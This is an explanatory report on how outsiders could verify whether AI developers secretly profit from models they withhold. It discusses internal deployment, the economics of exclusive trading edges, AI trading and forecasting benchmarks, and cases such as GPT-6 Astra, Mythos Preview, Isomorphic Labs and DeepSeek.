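# Verifying whether an AI developer is secretly profiting from a model it has withheld

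## What would count as hidden commercial use of a withheld model

The developer of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model can use it for weeks or months, and sometimes indefinitely, while customers, competitors and most regulators cannot. During that time, the developer could secretly use the model to trade on financial markets, build products or companies, or gain an advantage over firms it deals with. This possibility is not evidence that any developer has done so. Regulators, investors and customers would still like to know whether any has, and what they can find out depends on exactly what they are looking for.

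### Frontier models and the reasons for withholding them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose models and systems as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays would not qualify. Lawmakers tend to want a fixed threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies the term "frontier model" to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, and any commercial use of a model, open or hidden, consists of inference.

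A withheld model is one that its developer can use but has not made generally available. Developers most often delay release for safety testing. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies for testing and refinement. Security concerns can also lead a developer to decide against general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

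Governments can also ask a developer to restrict a model's release. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. This was the first such advance request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to any such process becoming the long-term default. It released the model widely in July, after further government testing, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

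Sometimes a developer withholds a model because it lacks the machines to serve it to millions of people. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in August 2025 for not offering models better than GPT-5. A company whose model speeds up its own research may also not want to sell the same help to its rivals. Outsiders can check a government request more easily than these reasons because the government can confirm it, whereas they mostly have to take the developer's word about a chip shortage or a wish to stay ahead.

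A developer may withhold a model briefly or permanently. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with added safeguards, less than three months after Preview. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on internal debates at the two companies, including whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. The podcaster and essayist Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), expects the gap between internal and public models to widen.

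### Internal deployment and selective access

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, when the model is not yet operational. An internally deployed model is already doing work and producing value, but only for its developer. The work may be in human resources, legal affairs or research (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025).

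*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader boundary than exclusive access. It counts any model that performs privileged tasks inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. That boundary suits the paper's focus on safety. Exclusivity matters more for commercial advantage, because a model that anyone can rent gives its developer much less advantage over competitors, though it may still give some. Kwon and Casper note that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, so a public model can have an unrestricted version that remains withheld.

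SB 53, as CounselStack reproduces it, uses "deploy" to mean making a frontier model available to a third party. A company could therefore truthfully say that it has not deployed a model, in the statute's sense, while its whole staff uses the model every day. The act addresses internal use in separate provisions.

Selective access, in which a developer gives a withheld model to chosen partners, falls between internal use and general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* did this with Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic set prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic was therefore selling a withheld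 model, but it had announced the sale and published the price.

### Three forms of hidden commercial use

Hidden commercial use means using a withheld model to make money or gain market power without telling regulators, investors, customers or the public. Nearly everything a company does eventually serves revenue, including an engineer's use of a model to tidy up code, so a workable definition excludes routine work on products the developer openly sells. It also counts use as hidden only if the people who weren't told would have acted differently had they known.

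A developer can disclose a use to one party and not to another, so calling a use "undisclosed" means little without saying to whom. During the limited preview of GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI told the US government which partners were taking part, but its public announcement mentioned only "a small group of trusted partners".

Trading financial assets is the most obvious form. For example, a developer might lend its withheld model to an investment fund that it owns. The model reads ten years of a drug company's published trial results and finds that the figures cannot all be right. The fund bets against the company's shares. A month later the company corrects its results and the share price halves. Investors who bought from the fund in the meantime bear the loss. Other investors pay too, because dealers who suspect that somebody in the market knows more than they do will quote worse prices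 to everybody. The fund used only public documents. If it had instead bet against a tax-software firm because the developer was about to release a model that could do the firm's work, it would have been trading on the developer's confidential plans, which raises a different legal question.

Using a withheld model to build products or companies takes longer. For example, a developer might sell its public model to a dozen makers of bookkeeping software while its staff use a stronger, withheld model to write a competing program, which a new company sells under another name. The dozen firms would suffer most, along with their investors and employees, because they were paying a supplier that competed with them and kept the better model for itself. Bookkeepers who buy the new program may well gain, at least until the older firms close and the price goes up.

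A developer can use a withheld model as leverage over customers, rivals or partners without making a trade or launching a product. Suppose two freight companies are renewing their contracts with a developer. The developer privately tells Company A that a much stronger model exists, and offers early use of it if Company A drops a competing AI supplier for five years. Company A accepts. Company B renews at the list price, believing that the best model on the list is the best the developer has. Company B is now at a disadvantage it doesn't know about, and the competing supplier has lost a customer and may never learn why.

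### Whether it happened, whether anyone was told, whether it was unlawful

In each of these cases, an investigator has to establish whether the use took place, whether the developer disclosed it, and whether it broke a law. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and treating it as if it did causes much confusion.

Most publicly known internal use is lawful, ordinary and openly acknowledged. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage internal systems, and published those facts six weeks later. Pistillo collects similar acknowledgements for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. In such statements, developers usually confirm that staff used a model but don't list every purpose, which is normal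 for a safety document and not a sign of concealment.

Whether an undisclosed use is unlawful depends on whether a rule required the developer to report it or forbade the conduct itself. A developer that uses a withheld model to compare office leases, and tells no one, has probably broken no rule. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons for confidentiality, because details of internal use can reveal working methods to competitors and details of safeguards can help attackers get around them. Disclosure also doesn't make forbidden conduct lawful. Two companies that agree to divide up their customers can still be liable under competition law even if they announce the agreement in a press release.

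### Detecting a violation and verifying that there was none

To detect a violation, an investigator needs to find only one instance of hidden commercial use. An authentic trading record or email, or a credible witness, may be enough. To verify that no violation occurred, the investigator has to rule out hidden use of every withheld model, including versions that no outsider has heard of, by every employee and affiliate with access, through any account or company, over the whole period in question.

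Internal deployment makes this difficulty worse. When a company sells a model, users report on it, researchers and journalists examine it, and competitors analyze how it works. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of this information, so regulators cannot independently determine which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They call the problem circular because regulators need information to oversee companies, but only oversight could compel companies to disclose it.

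Written disclosures help a little because, as Charnock and colleagues observe, they create a record against which others can check later claims. Once a developer has stated in writing which departments use a withheld model, and for what, an inspector has a list to test rather than a bare denial. One contrary document would show the list to be false, but the list itself doesn't prove that it is complete.

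### Weighing a clue

Much of the evidence that outsiders can obtain will fall well short of proof in either direction. It will consist of clues, such as an odd hire, an unexplained subsidiary or a run of well-timed trades. Probability theory has a simple rule for how far a clue should change one's mind, known as Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely hidden use seemed before the clue was found, and the posterior odds express how likely it seems afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if there is hidden use, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none.

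Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a developer is secretly trading at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The developer then hires several specialists in automated trading. Suppose also that 30% of developers that trade in secret would make such hires, and that 10% of the others would too, perhaps because they want banks as customers. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. Among 1,000 such developers, 50 would trade in secret, and 15 of those would make the hires, as would 95 of the other 950. Only 15 of the 110 developers with trading specialists would therefore be secret traders.

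The clue has nearly tripled the probability, but the innocent explanation is still about six times likelier. The result also depends heavily on the prior, which is a judgement based partly on whether keeping a model private would be profitable. With a prior of 1%, the same clue gives about 3%; with a prior of 20%, it gives 43%. Getting from 5% to 95% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 361, which requires six independent clues of this strength, and two news stories that rest on the same anonymous source count as one clue.

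Some striking facts provide almost no evidence of hidden use because they are about as likely without it as with it, which means their likelihood ratio is close to 1. For example, Mills reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, but developers with nothing to hide would have such models too. A refusal to discuss internal work is similarly weak evidence, since developers have many legitimate reasons to refuse.

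The rule also applies to a search that finds nothing. Stix and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous ability when testing an AI model may not show that the ability is absent. When inspectors search a company's conduct and find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the starting probability is again 5% and the inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they had a 90% chance of discovering any hidden use, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If they had a 50% chance, it falls only to about 2.6%, and if they had a 10% chance, to about 4.5%.

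## Whether keeping a model private would pay

A developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up whatever customers would have paid for it. Keeping the model private pays only if the developer can earn more by using it, or if it can go on selling a weaker model without losing many customers.

### Why an exclusive edge can be worth more than a shared one

In *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Abramovitch (2026) argues that developers will eventually find it more profitable to use their models privately than to sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far relied on investors to fund their growth, and Abramovitch thinks private investors can afford only about one more round of losses. Raising prices would be hard, because customers can easily switch suppliers and open-source competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months. Developers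 could instead start their own businesses using models that nobody else has. The main example is trading, an industry that Abramovitch estimates earns about $200 billion a year.

A trader's edge is whatever lets the trader profit at other people's expense, such as noticing a mispriced asset first. It is worth more when fewer others have it. In an example from the comments under the essay, bitcoin sells for 1% more on one exchange than on another, and traders can move $100 million a year across the gap. A single firm that buys on the cheap exchange and sells on the expensive one earns $1 million a year. If a second firm finds the gap, it will accept a smaller profit per trade to win business, and the gap might narrow to 0.5%. If the two firms split the remaining $500,000 equally, the first firm's income falls by three quarters, to $250,000.

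Abramovitch generalises this into a rule that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that hold it. With *n* firms, the total in the bitcoin example is $1 million divided by *n*, and each firm gets $1 million divided by *n*². Ten firms would earn $10,000 each, so a developer that sold the edge to all ten could charge them at most $100,000 in total, but it could make $1 million by keeping the edge to itself. Real markets may not follow this rule exactly. If the second firm narrowed the gap by only a tenth, the two would still share $900,000.

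Even if the rule holds exactly, the developer doesn't have to do the trading itself. It could sell the edge to one experienced trading firm for most of the $1 million, on condition that nobody else gets it. The argument therefore supports keeping the edge exclusive, but it supports in-house trading only if the developer can trade about as well as a specialist.

One commenter made a similar point by asking why the owners of shopping centres lease out their units instead of running the shops themselves. Shopkeepers are better at running shops, and the owner collects part of their profit as rent. Someone replied that most shops have thin margins, so an owner gains little by replacing the shopkeepers, while trading can be extremely profitable for whoever has the best model. Selling access also makes sense for most uses of a model because one customer's use doesn't make it less useful to others.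 For example, a developer can sell the same model to an accountant who checks invoices and to a hospital. Exclusivity matters most where users compete for the same money, as in trading.

Trading profits may also be small for a large developer. A former quantitative trader in the discussion estimated that such a company could set up a trading firm in under a year and make $1 billion or more after expenses. Another commenter put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $44 billion, with about $22 billion left after the cost of serving its models. On these rough figures, $1 billion from trading would not make up for losing even 5% of sales. Abramovitch expects developers to avoid this loss by continuing to sell their second-best models. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because the developer's public business would look much the same.

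### Short leads and missing skills

If competitors will have an equally good model in six months, a developer has only six months to exploit its own. In the bitcoin example, it would earn $500,000 before it had to share. But a short lead doesn't clearly favour selling, because it also limits what customers will pay. One participant guessed that a developer could charge perhaps 20% more for a newer model when the older one was good enough for most work. A short lead does favour private businesses that earn money quickly. A trading strategy can make money on its first day, but a new drug takes years to reach patients, and by then rivals will have caught up with the model that helped design it.

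Developers may also lack the skills to profit from a private model. A commenter pointed out that managing a pharmaceutical laboratory takes experience that the heads of software companies don't have, and expected them to enter other software businesses first. Trading is a closer fit, since many of the developers' employees used to work at trading firms. But a firm that offers to buy and sell at stated prices suffers from adverse selection, in which better-informed traders accept its offers mainly when the prices are wrong. A participant in the discussion thought that, because of this, the models of spring 2026 were not good enough to trade unsupervised.

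Models might still make money in markets too small to interest anyone else. The same discussion gives the hypothetical example of a market in Chile with $10,000 of trading a day. A profit of 1% would bring in $100, too little to pay a human trader but more than the $20 it might cost to run the AI. A developer could trade in many such markets at once, although any competitor with a cheap and adequate model could do the same.

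### Selling products and keeping the model

*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, by Alex Kantrowitz (Big Technology, July 2026), applies a similar argument to ordinary products. Its advice depends on how far ahead a developer is. A developer with a long lead should sell access to its model at a high price, because customers have no comparable alternative. If several developers have equally good models, access becomes cheap and the profit comes from products built on top of the models. A developer with a narrow lead, which is where Kantrowitz placed OpenAI and Anthropic, may do best to keep its top model and use it to build products that rivals can't match. It will soon be competing on products anyway, and selling the model would help rivals build theirs.

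Kantrowitz called the scenario unlikely for two reasons. Withholding the best models would probably wreck a developer's sales of model access, a serious problem for companies preparing to go public. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also rejected the idea that week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and calling concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". In August, Altman again warned against a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

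These statements are some evidence of Altman's intentions, and going back on them would be embarrassing. But they don't bind OpenAI, and they leave room for delay. A company can mean to release every model and still have sole use of each one for several months, which may be long enough to trade on it or get a product started.

### How a backtest can flatter a model

All of these arguments depend on a better model giving its developer an edge. Researchers can check this for models that are on sale. The cheapest method is a backtest, which replays old prices and news and records what the model would have bought and sold. Its main weakness is that the model's training data may cover the period being tested. A model trained on text up to 2025 has processed thousands of articles about the fall in technology shares in 2022. If researchers run a backtest set in January 2022 and ask the model whether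 to hold those shares, a correct answer may reflect recall rather than foresight.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured how large this effect can be by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it market data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the stocks had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

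News can contaminate a backtest too. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline published at 16:05 appears alongside the 16:00 closing price. The simulated trader can then buy at a price set before the news came out. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a company's shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at its actual time and traded at the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade.

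A researcher can avoid the memory problem by testing only on months after the model's training data ends, as *StockBench* (2025) does. That leaves a short sample from a single kind of market, in which almost any strategy might do well by chance. Wang instead used three longer periods: the rising US market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Wang ran the models with real company names and dates, and also with both disguised to limit recall. Six models from four companies traded 56 large US stocks, starting with $100,000 of simulated money and paying realistic trading costs.

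In 91 runs, Wang found no significant alpha, which is the return left after accounting for the overall market and common investing styles, such as favouring fast-growing companies. Average alpha was -2.3% a year, with a margin of error that reached barely above zero. The models' trades did about as well as trades in randomly chosen stocks from the same industries. Removing the headlines or replacing them with headlines about other companies made no measurable difference to returns. In 2020 and 2026, a mechanical rule that followed price trends made more than any of the models.

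This is good evidence against a large edge for these models when used this way. They chose only from very large companies, which professional investors already study closely, and decided once every five trading days. They were small and mid-size models, and none was its developer's strongest.

### What happened when models traded live

A live test avoids the memory problem, because future prices can't be in a model's training data. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. A contract there pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The models could search the web and traded every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days in early 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting funds.

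Some of the loss came from the cost of trading. Contracts often sell for 2 to 5 cents less than they cost to buy, so a model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 immediately loses 4%. The choice of market also mattered. For four of those weeks, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, a rival exchange where they could pick their own bets, and lost only 1.1% on average. They traded much less there, and one made no trades.

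*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues at DX Research Group, describes a much larger sample from their two systems. In one, 3,505 AI-run accounts traded speculative cryptocurrencies with their users' money for 21 days. In the other, 91 to 117 AI agents were active at any time from June to August 2026, trading contracts that track asset prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The agents in the second system made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for ordinary customers of the same exchange.

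Models did better in other live tests. *AI-Trader* (2025), which covered US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, found that models beat the market more readily where trading was heavy than where government policy drove prices. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports a "very encouraging" return from an AI agent that traded real money on Kalshi for a month with a betting strategy designed for uncertain forecasts. One agent's good month could easily be luck, but the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that the rule for turning forecasts into bets may matter as much as the model.

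The most dramatic results come from companies that sell forecasting products. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats one founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another's that a system beat the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims, but they are the founders' own, and people whose systems lost money are less likely to say so at a conference. A strategy that works with $35 may also fail with $35 million, because large orders move the price against the buyer.

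### Whether better models earn more

The trading tests don't show that stronger models reliably earn more, so an outsider can't use them to estimate a withheld model's profits by extending a trend. Barton and colleagues gave several frontier models the same 416 situations from their live systems and found no statistically significant difference in decision quality. *NextFund* (2026) followed eight models through the first half of 2026. In the first quarter, all eight lost money on US stocks, with Kimi-K2.6 losing least, at 2.89%. In the second quarter, Qwen3.5-Flash led with a gain of 12.23%. The rankings differed again in China and Hong Kong.

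Luck can hide a real difference between models. Wang found that two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Forecasting tournaments give clearer evidence because they score each prediction directly, without the effect of trading costs. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters, using a logarithmic score on which zero means the teams are equal. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, -1.25 in spring 2026 and -0.26 in summer 2026. In 2025, the AI team gave the outcomes that occurred roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the difference was well under 1% and no longer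 statistically significant. More computation also seems to help. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a different test. The institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human predictions all dated from 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself lists the age of the human data as a caveat. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also held five of the top ten places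 in Metaculus's summer cup in August, though its author works with one of the competing companies.

To make money, a model has to forecast more accurately than the market, so matching an expert is not enough. If a model correctly gives an event a 70% chance and the contract already costs 70 cents, there is no profit in buying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench data to compare 527 sets of forecasts with market prices. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for a few of the 527 looking good by chance. The strongest candidates, the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI, would each pass an ordinary statistical test if it were the only entry tested.

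ForecastBench gives many models a recent market price along with the question, and Dominus shows how much of their skill comes from that price. Answering 50% to every question scores 50 on the benchmark. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Simply copying the price would have scored about 70.9.

### What public tests leave open about withheld models

Public tests can only cover models that researchers can access, and the best forecasting systems are usually public models with added research tools. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind these specialised systems. If so, a developer whose internal model is six months ahead of its public one might already match the best of these systems without building any tools. It could then add tools, private data and experienced traders, none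 of which the models in these contests had.

The tests could also miss an edge that would be very valuable to a large investor. Wang estimates that a single run, covering about a year of trading, could reliably detect an alpha only if it were around 14% a year or more. Such a run would miss an alpha of 2%, which would bring in $200 million a year on $10 billion of investments. On the other hand, a system that does well with a $10,000 account may lose its advantage as its orders grow.

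A further problem is that anyone with a profitable strategy, including a developer secretly making money with a withheld model, has a reason to keep it out of public contests, since by Abramovitch's argument it loses value as others learn of it. Developers do sometimes enter unfamiliar models. One of the six in Zhang and colleagues' contest was a version of xAI's Grok that competed as "mystery-model-alpha". It was up 15.5% at its peak in early February and had the best result of the six after 34 days, a loss of 4.4%, but it finished the contest down 20.0%. That result is weak evidence of how other withheld models would perform.

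## What developers have been seen doing with models before release

Public tests can't measure what a developer gains from a withheld model, but developers sometimes describe what they did with one, usually after it has gone on sale.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's head start

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days later Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product Codex, wrote on X that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux added that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months and would launch the results at DevDay, its developer conference in late September, instead of in mid-2027. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), a newsletter essay on the advantage of using a model before anyone else can, reproduced the post.

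OpenAI's own publications show roughly how long the head start lasted. Staff had Astra "weeks before launch", according to *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers. *Research acceleration* (2026) mentions experiments on "Astra-class" models between 20 July and 6 August, about four to six weeks before the release. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security research environments after early signs that it might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company also began requiring Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before internal use, according to *Safety overview* (2026). An ordinary engineer or marketer may therefore have had Astra for much less time than it existed before release.

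The uses OpenAI describes are unremarkable. Its developer and marketing teams turned three hours of footage from several cameras into a promotional video. Its engineers traced slow Codex sessions in a test environment to the way the software allocated memory. Their fix cut the delay per turn by 96% but raised peak memory use by about 30%. More money is at stake in hardware, because a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres can save a great deal from a small gain in efficiency. Liberty notes that within a week of the release, OpenAI was reporting that Codex with Astra had helped to program OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, and that some of the code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts.

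Sottiaux runs one of the teams that benefited, so the post is much better evidence than a competitor's guess, but it is still imprecise. The middle of 2027 is about nine months after DevDay, not six, and the post gives no measure of productivity. It also praised a product OpenAI had just begun to sell. OpenAI is more cautious in its research account, noting that its computing power had also grown significantly and that counts of code or experiments are hard to translate into progress.

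If the post is accurate, it shows that a withheld model gave its developer a commercial advantage and that the developer knew it. It doesn't establish hidden commercial use as defined here, because the definition excludes routine work on products that a developer openly sells. Competitors might still have wanted to know sooner. At DevDay, OpenAI launched Dots, a personal assistant that runs around the clock. If a start-up had spent August preparing a similar assistant for the spring of 2027, its founders might have hurried or built something else had they known that Astra was speeding up OpenAI's launches.

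OpenAI already had a stronger model by the time customers got Astra. On 8 September it announced that a next-generation model, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, using about 10,000 agents at once. Liberty asks whether a private lead like this grows faster than it is lost. If a developer always has its newest model three months before its customers do, and each model saves a month of work on the next, competitors without a similar saving fall another month behind with every generation. Liberty doesn't claim that Astra helped to build the stronger model, and the timing may rule that out.

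OpenAI also confirmed on 28 September, the day before DevDay, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, and OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October. After DevDay, Sottiaux said the decision was a source of pride, in an interview that 董 published in Chinese as *“重置之神”Tibo*. Outsiders can't tell from the cancelled launch whether staff have stopped using the model.

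OpenAI looked capable because of the solved problem and careful because of the cancelled launch. Scribner (2026) noted in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* that the conference took place while the company faced scrutiny over safety. Companies have more reason to publicise such cases than to publicise a withheld model that is quietly winning them contracts. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample and a poor basis for estimating how often developers use withheld models for profit.

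### Mythos Preview and its chosen partners

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a model that was available inside a company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Anthropic published the starting date, so the public has a more exact timetable for Mythos Preview than for Astra. Unlike with Astra, however, there is no comparable public statement from a senior employee about what the head start was worth.

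After the announcement, the selected partners of Project Glasswing also had a head start. If two banks run the same payment software and only one has access to Mythos Preview, that bank could find a serious flaw in April and protect itself that week, while the other would have to wait until somebody published a repair. This advantage comes from the purpose that Anthropic announced, and the second bank also benefits once the repair is public. Anthropic later used the same programme to restrict access to its stronger model, Mythos 5.

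OpenAI did something similar for a shorter time. It first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations through its Daybreak Access programme, and promised it to paying users and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the early period was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities.

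Both companies disclosed this selective access to a withheld model. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's statements about the launch partners it named with what those companies say, but not check whether every partner used the model only for cybersecurity. A bank that used the model to study other companies' accounts instead of its own software would break Anthropic's terms without leaving any public sign, though Anthropic's usage records might show it.

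### Drug discovery, in the open

In 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a small start-up that applied AI to drug research. People who expect developers to keep their best models for themselves see the purchase as an early sign that they will. If Anthropic wanted to design medicines with a model that nobody else had, it would need people who know which experiments to run, and the purchase brings in some of that expertise, which a software company lacks.

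Anthropic would need the same drug scientists to sell software to drug companies, which it already does. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, a version of its model for biomedical researchers. A scientist who has worked on real drug projects can tell its engineers which tasks matter and when the model's answers are wrong. The purchase is public, but it doesn't establish that a withheld model was involved or that Anthropic intends to own any drugs.

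Later events could help distinguish the two explanations. A company with its own drug programme eventually patents particular molecules, hires people to run clinical trials and registers the trials, while a company that sells tools advertises and signs up customers. Anthropic could do both, so evidence of tool sales wouldn't rule out a drug programme.

Isomorphic Labs is a fuller example of a business built on a model that competitors couldn't have. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set it up in 2021 to discover drugs. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. They previewed the model in October 2023. In January 2024 Isomorphic announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drug makers together paid $82.5 million up front and could pay nearly $3 billion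 more if the work succeeds.

Outside scientists got access to AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, through a free website that barred commercial work and restricted which molecules they could study. Many protested that they couldn't check the published results without the code. In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the trained model, but rival drug companies still couldn't use it. In February 2026, Isomorphic announced a more accurate successor, which it calls its drug design engine, and kept the model and the details of its method private.

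AlphaFold 3 is too specialised to be a frontier model, but Alphabet withheld it from commercial users and made money from it. Alphabet did this openly, telling investors, partners and competitors what Isomorphic was for. Isomorphic had a commercial reason to be open, since it could hardly have persuaded Lilly and Novartis to pay for work based on a model they had never heard of. A developer that needs outside partners will often have to reveal at least part of its advantage to them.

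The case also suggests how slowly drug development can move, even with an exclusive model and the backing of one of the world's richest companies. Isomorphic put no drug into human trials in its first four years.

### A hedge fund's AI company and a trading rumour

The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund and runs DeepSeek. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a new AI research laboratory and said its work would be unrelated to the fund's financial business. Three months later the laboratory became a separate company, DeepSeek, with High-Flyer as its main backer.

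The AI developer DeepSeek and a trading firm have the same owner, and both have said so. Between the end of training and release, DeepSeek can use a model that the public can't, and the trading firm could in principle use it too. DeepSeek has usually published its main models for anyone to download, so any exclusive use ends at release.

The fact that High-Flyer and DeepSeek have the same owner is not evidence that the fund borrowed a DeepSeek model. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade for years before DeepSeek existed, so a good year at the fund wouldn't be evidence of it either. Money is also known to have moved from the fund to the lab, with trading profits going into AI research. To show that the fund used a withheld model, an investigator would need evidence connecting the two companies' daily work, such as a log of requests from the fund's staff to an unreleased model, followed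 by matching trades.

There is far less evidence about Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started with two colleagues in June 2024. Social media users have claimed that the company is "trading internally", but this is unconfirmed. When asked for a source, one person who repeated the claim pointed to a post on X as probably the first public report, and added that they had heard the claim many times.

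Hearing a rumour many times is little extra evidence if everyone got it from the same source. This rumour would probably spread even if it were false, because people naturally wonder how Safe Superintelligence might earn money before it has a product to sell. The company said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then.

The accusation of "trading internally" is ambiguous. It could mean that an AI system buys and sells shares with the company's money, that researchers test a model on a simulated market, or that the finance department invests cash the company hasn't yet spent. The first might be hidden commercial use if investors didn't know about it. The other two are routine at many technology companies.

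A checkable claim would identify the company or account that placed the trades, the model, the dates and the assets. It would come from a witness who could explain how they knew, or with a document that a reporter could authenticate. With the name of a trading company, for example, a reporter could look for its directors and question its broker or a former employee. The public claim about Safe Superintelligence includes none of these details, so it remains a rumour that is too vague for the company to disprove easily.

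### Suppliers that compete with their customers

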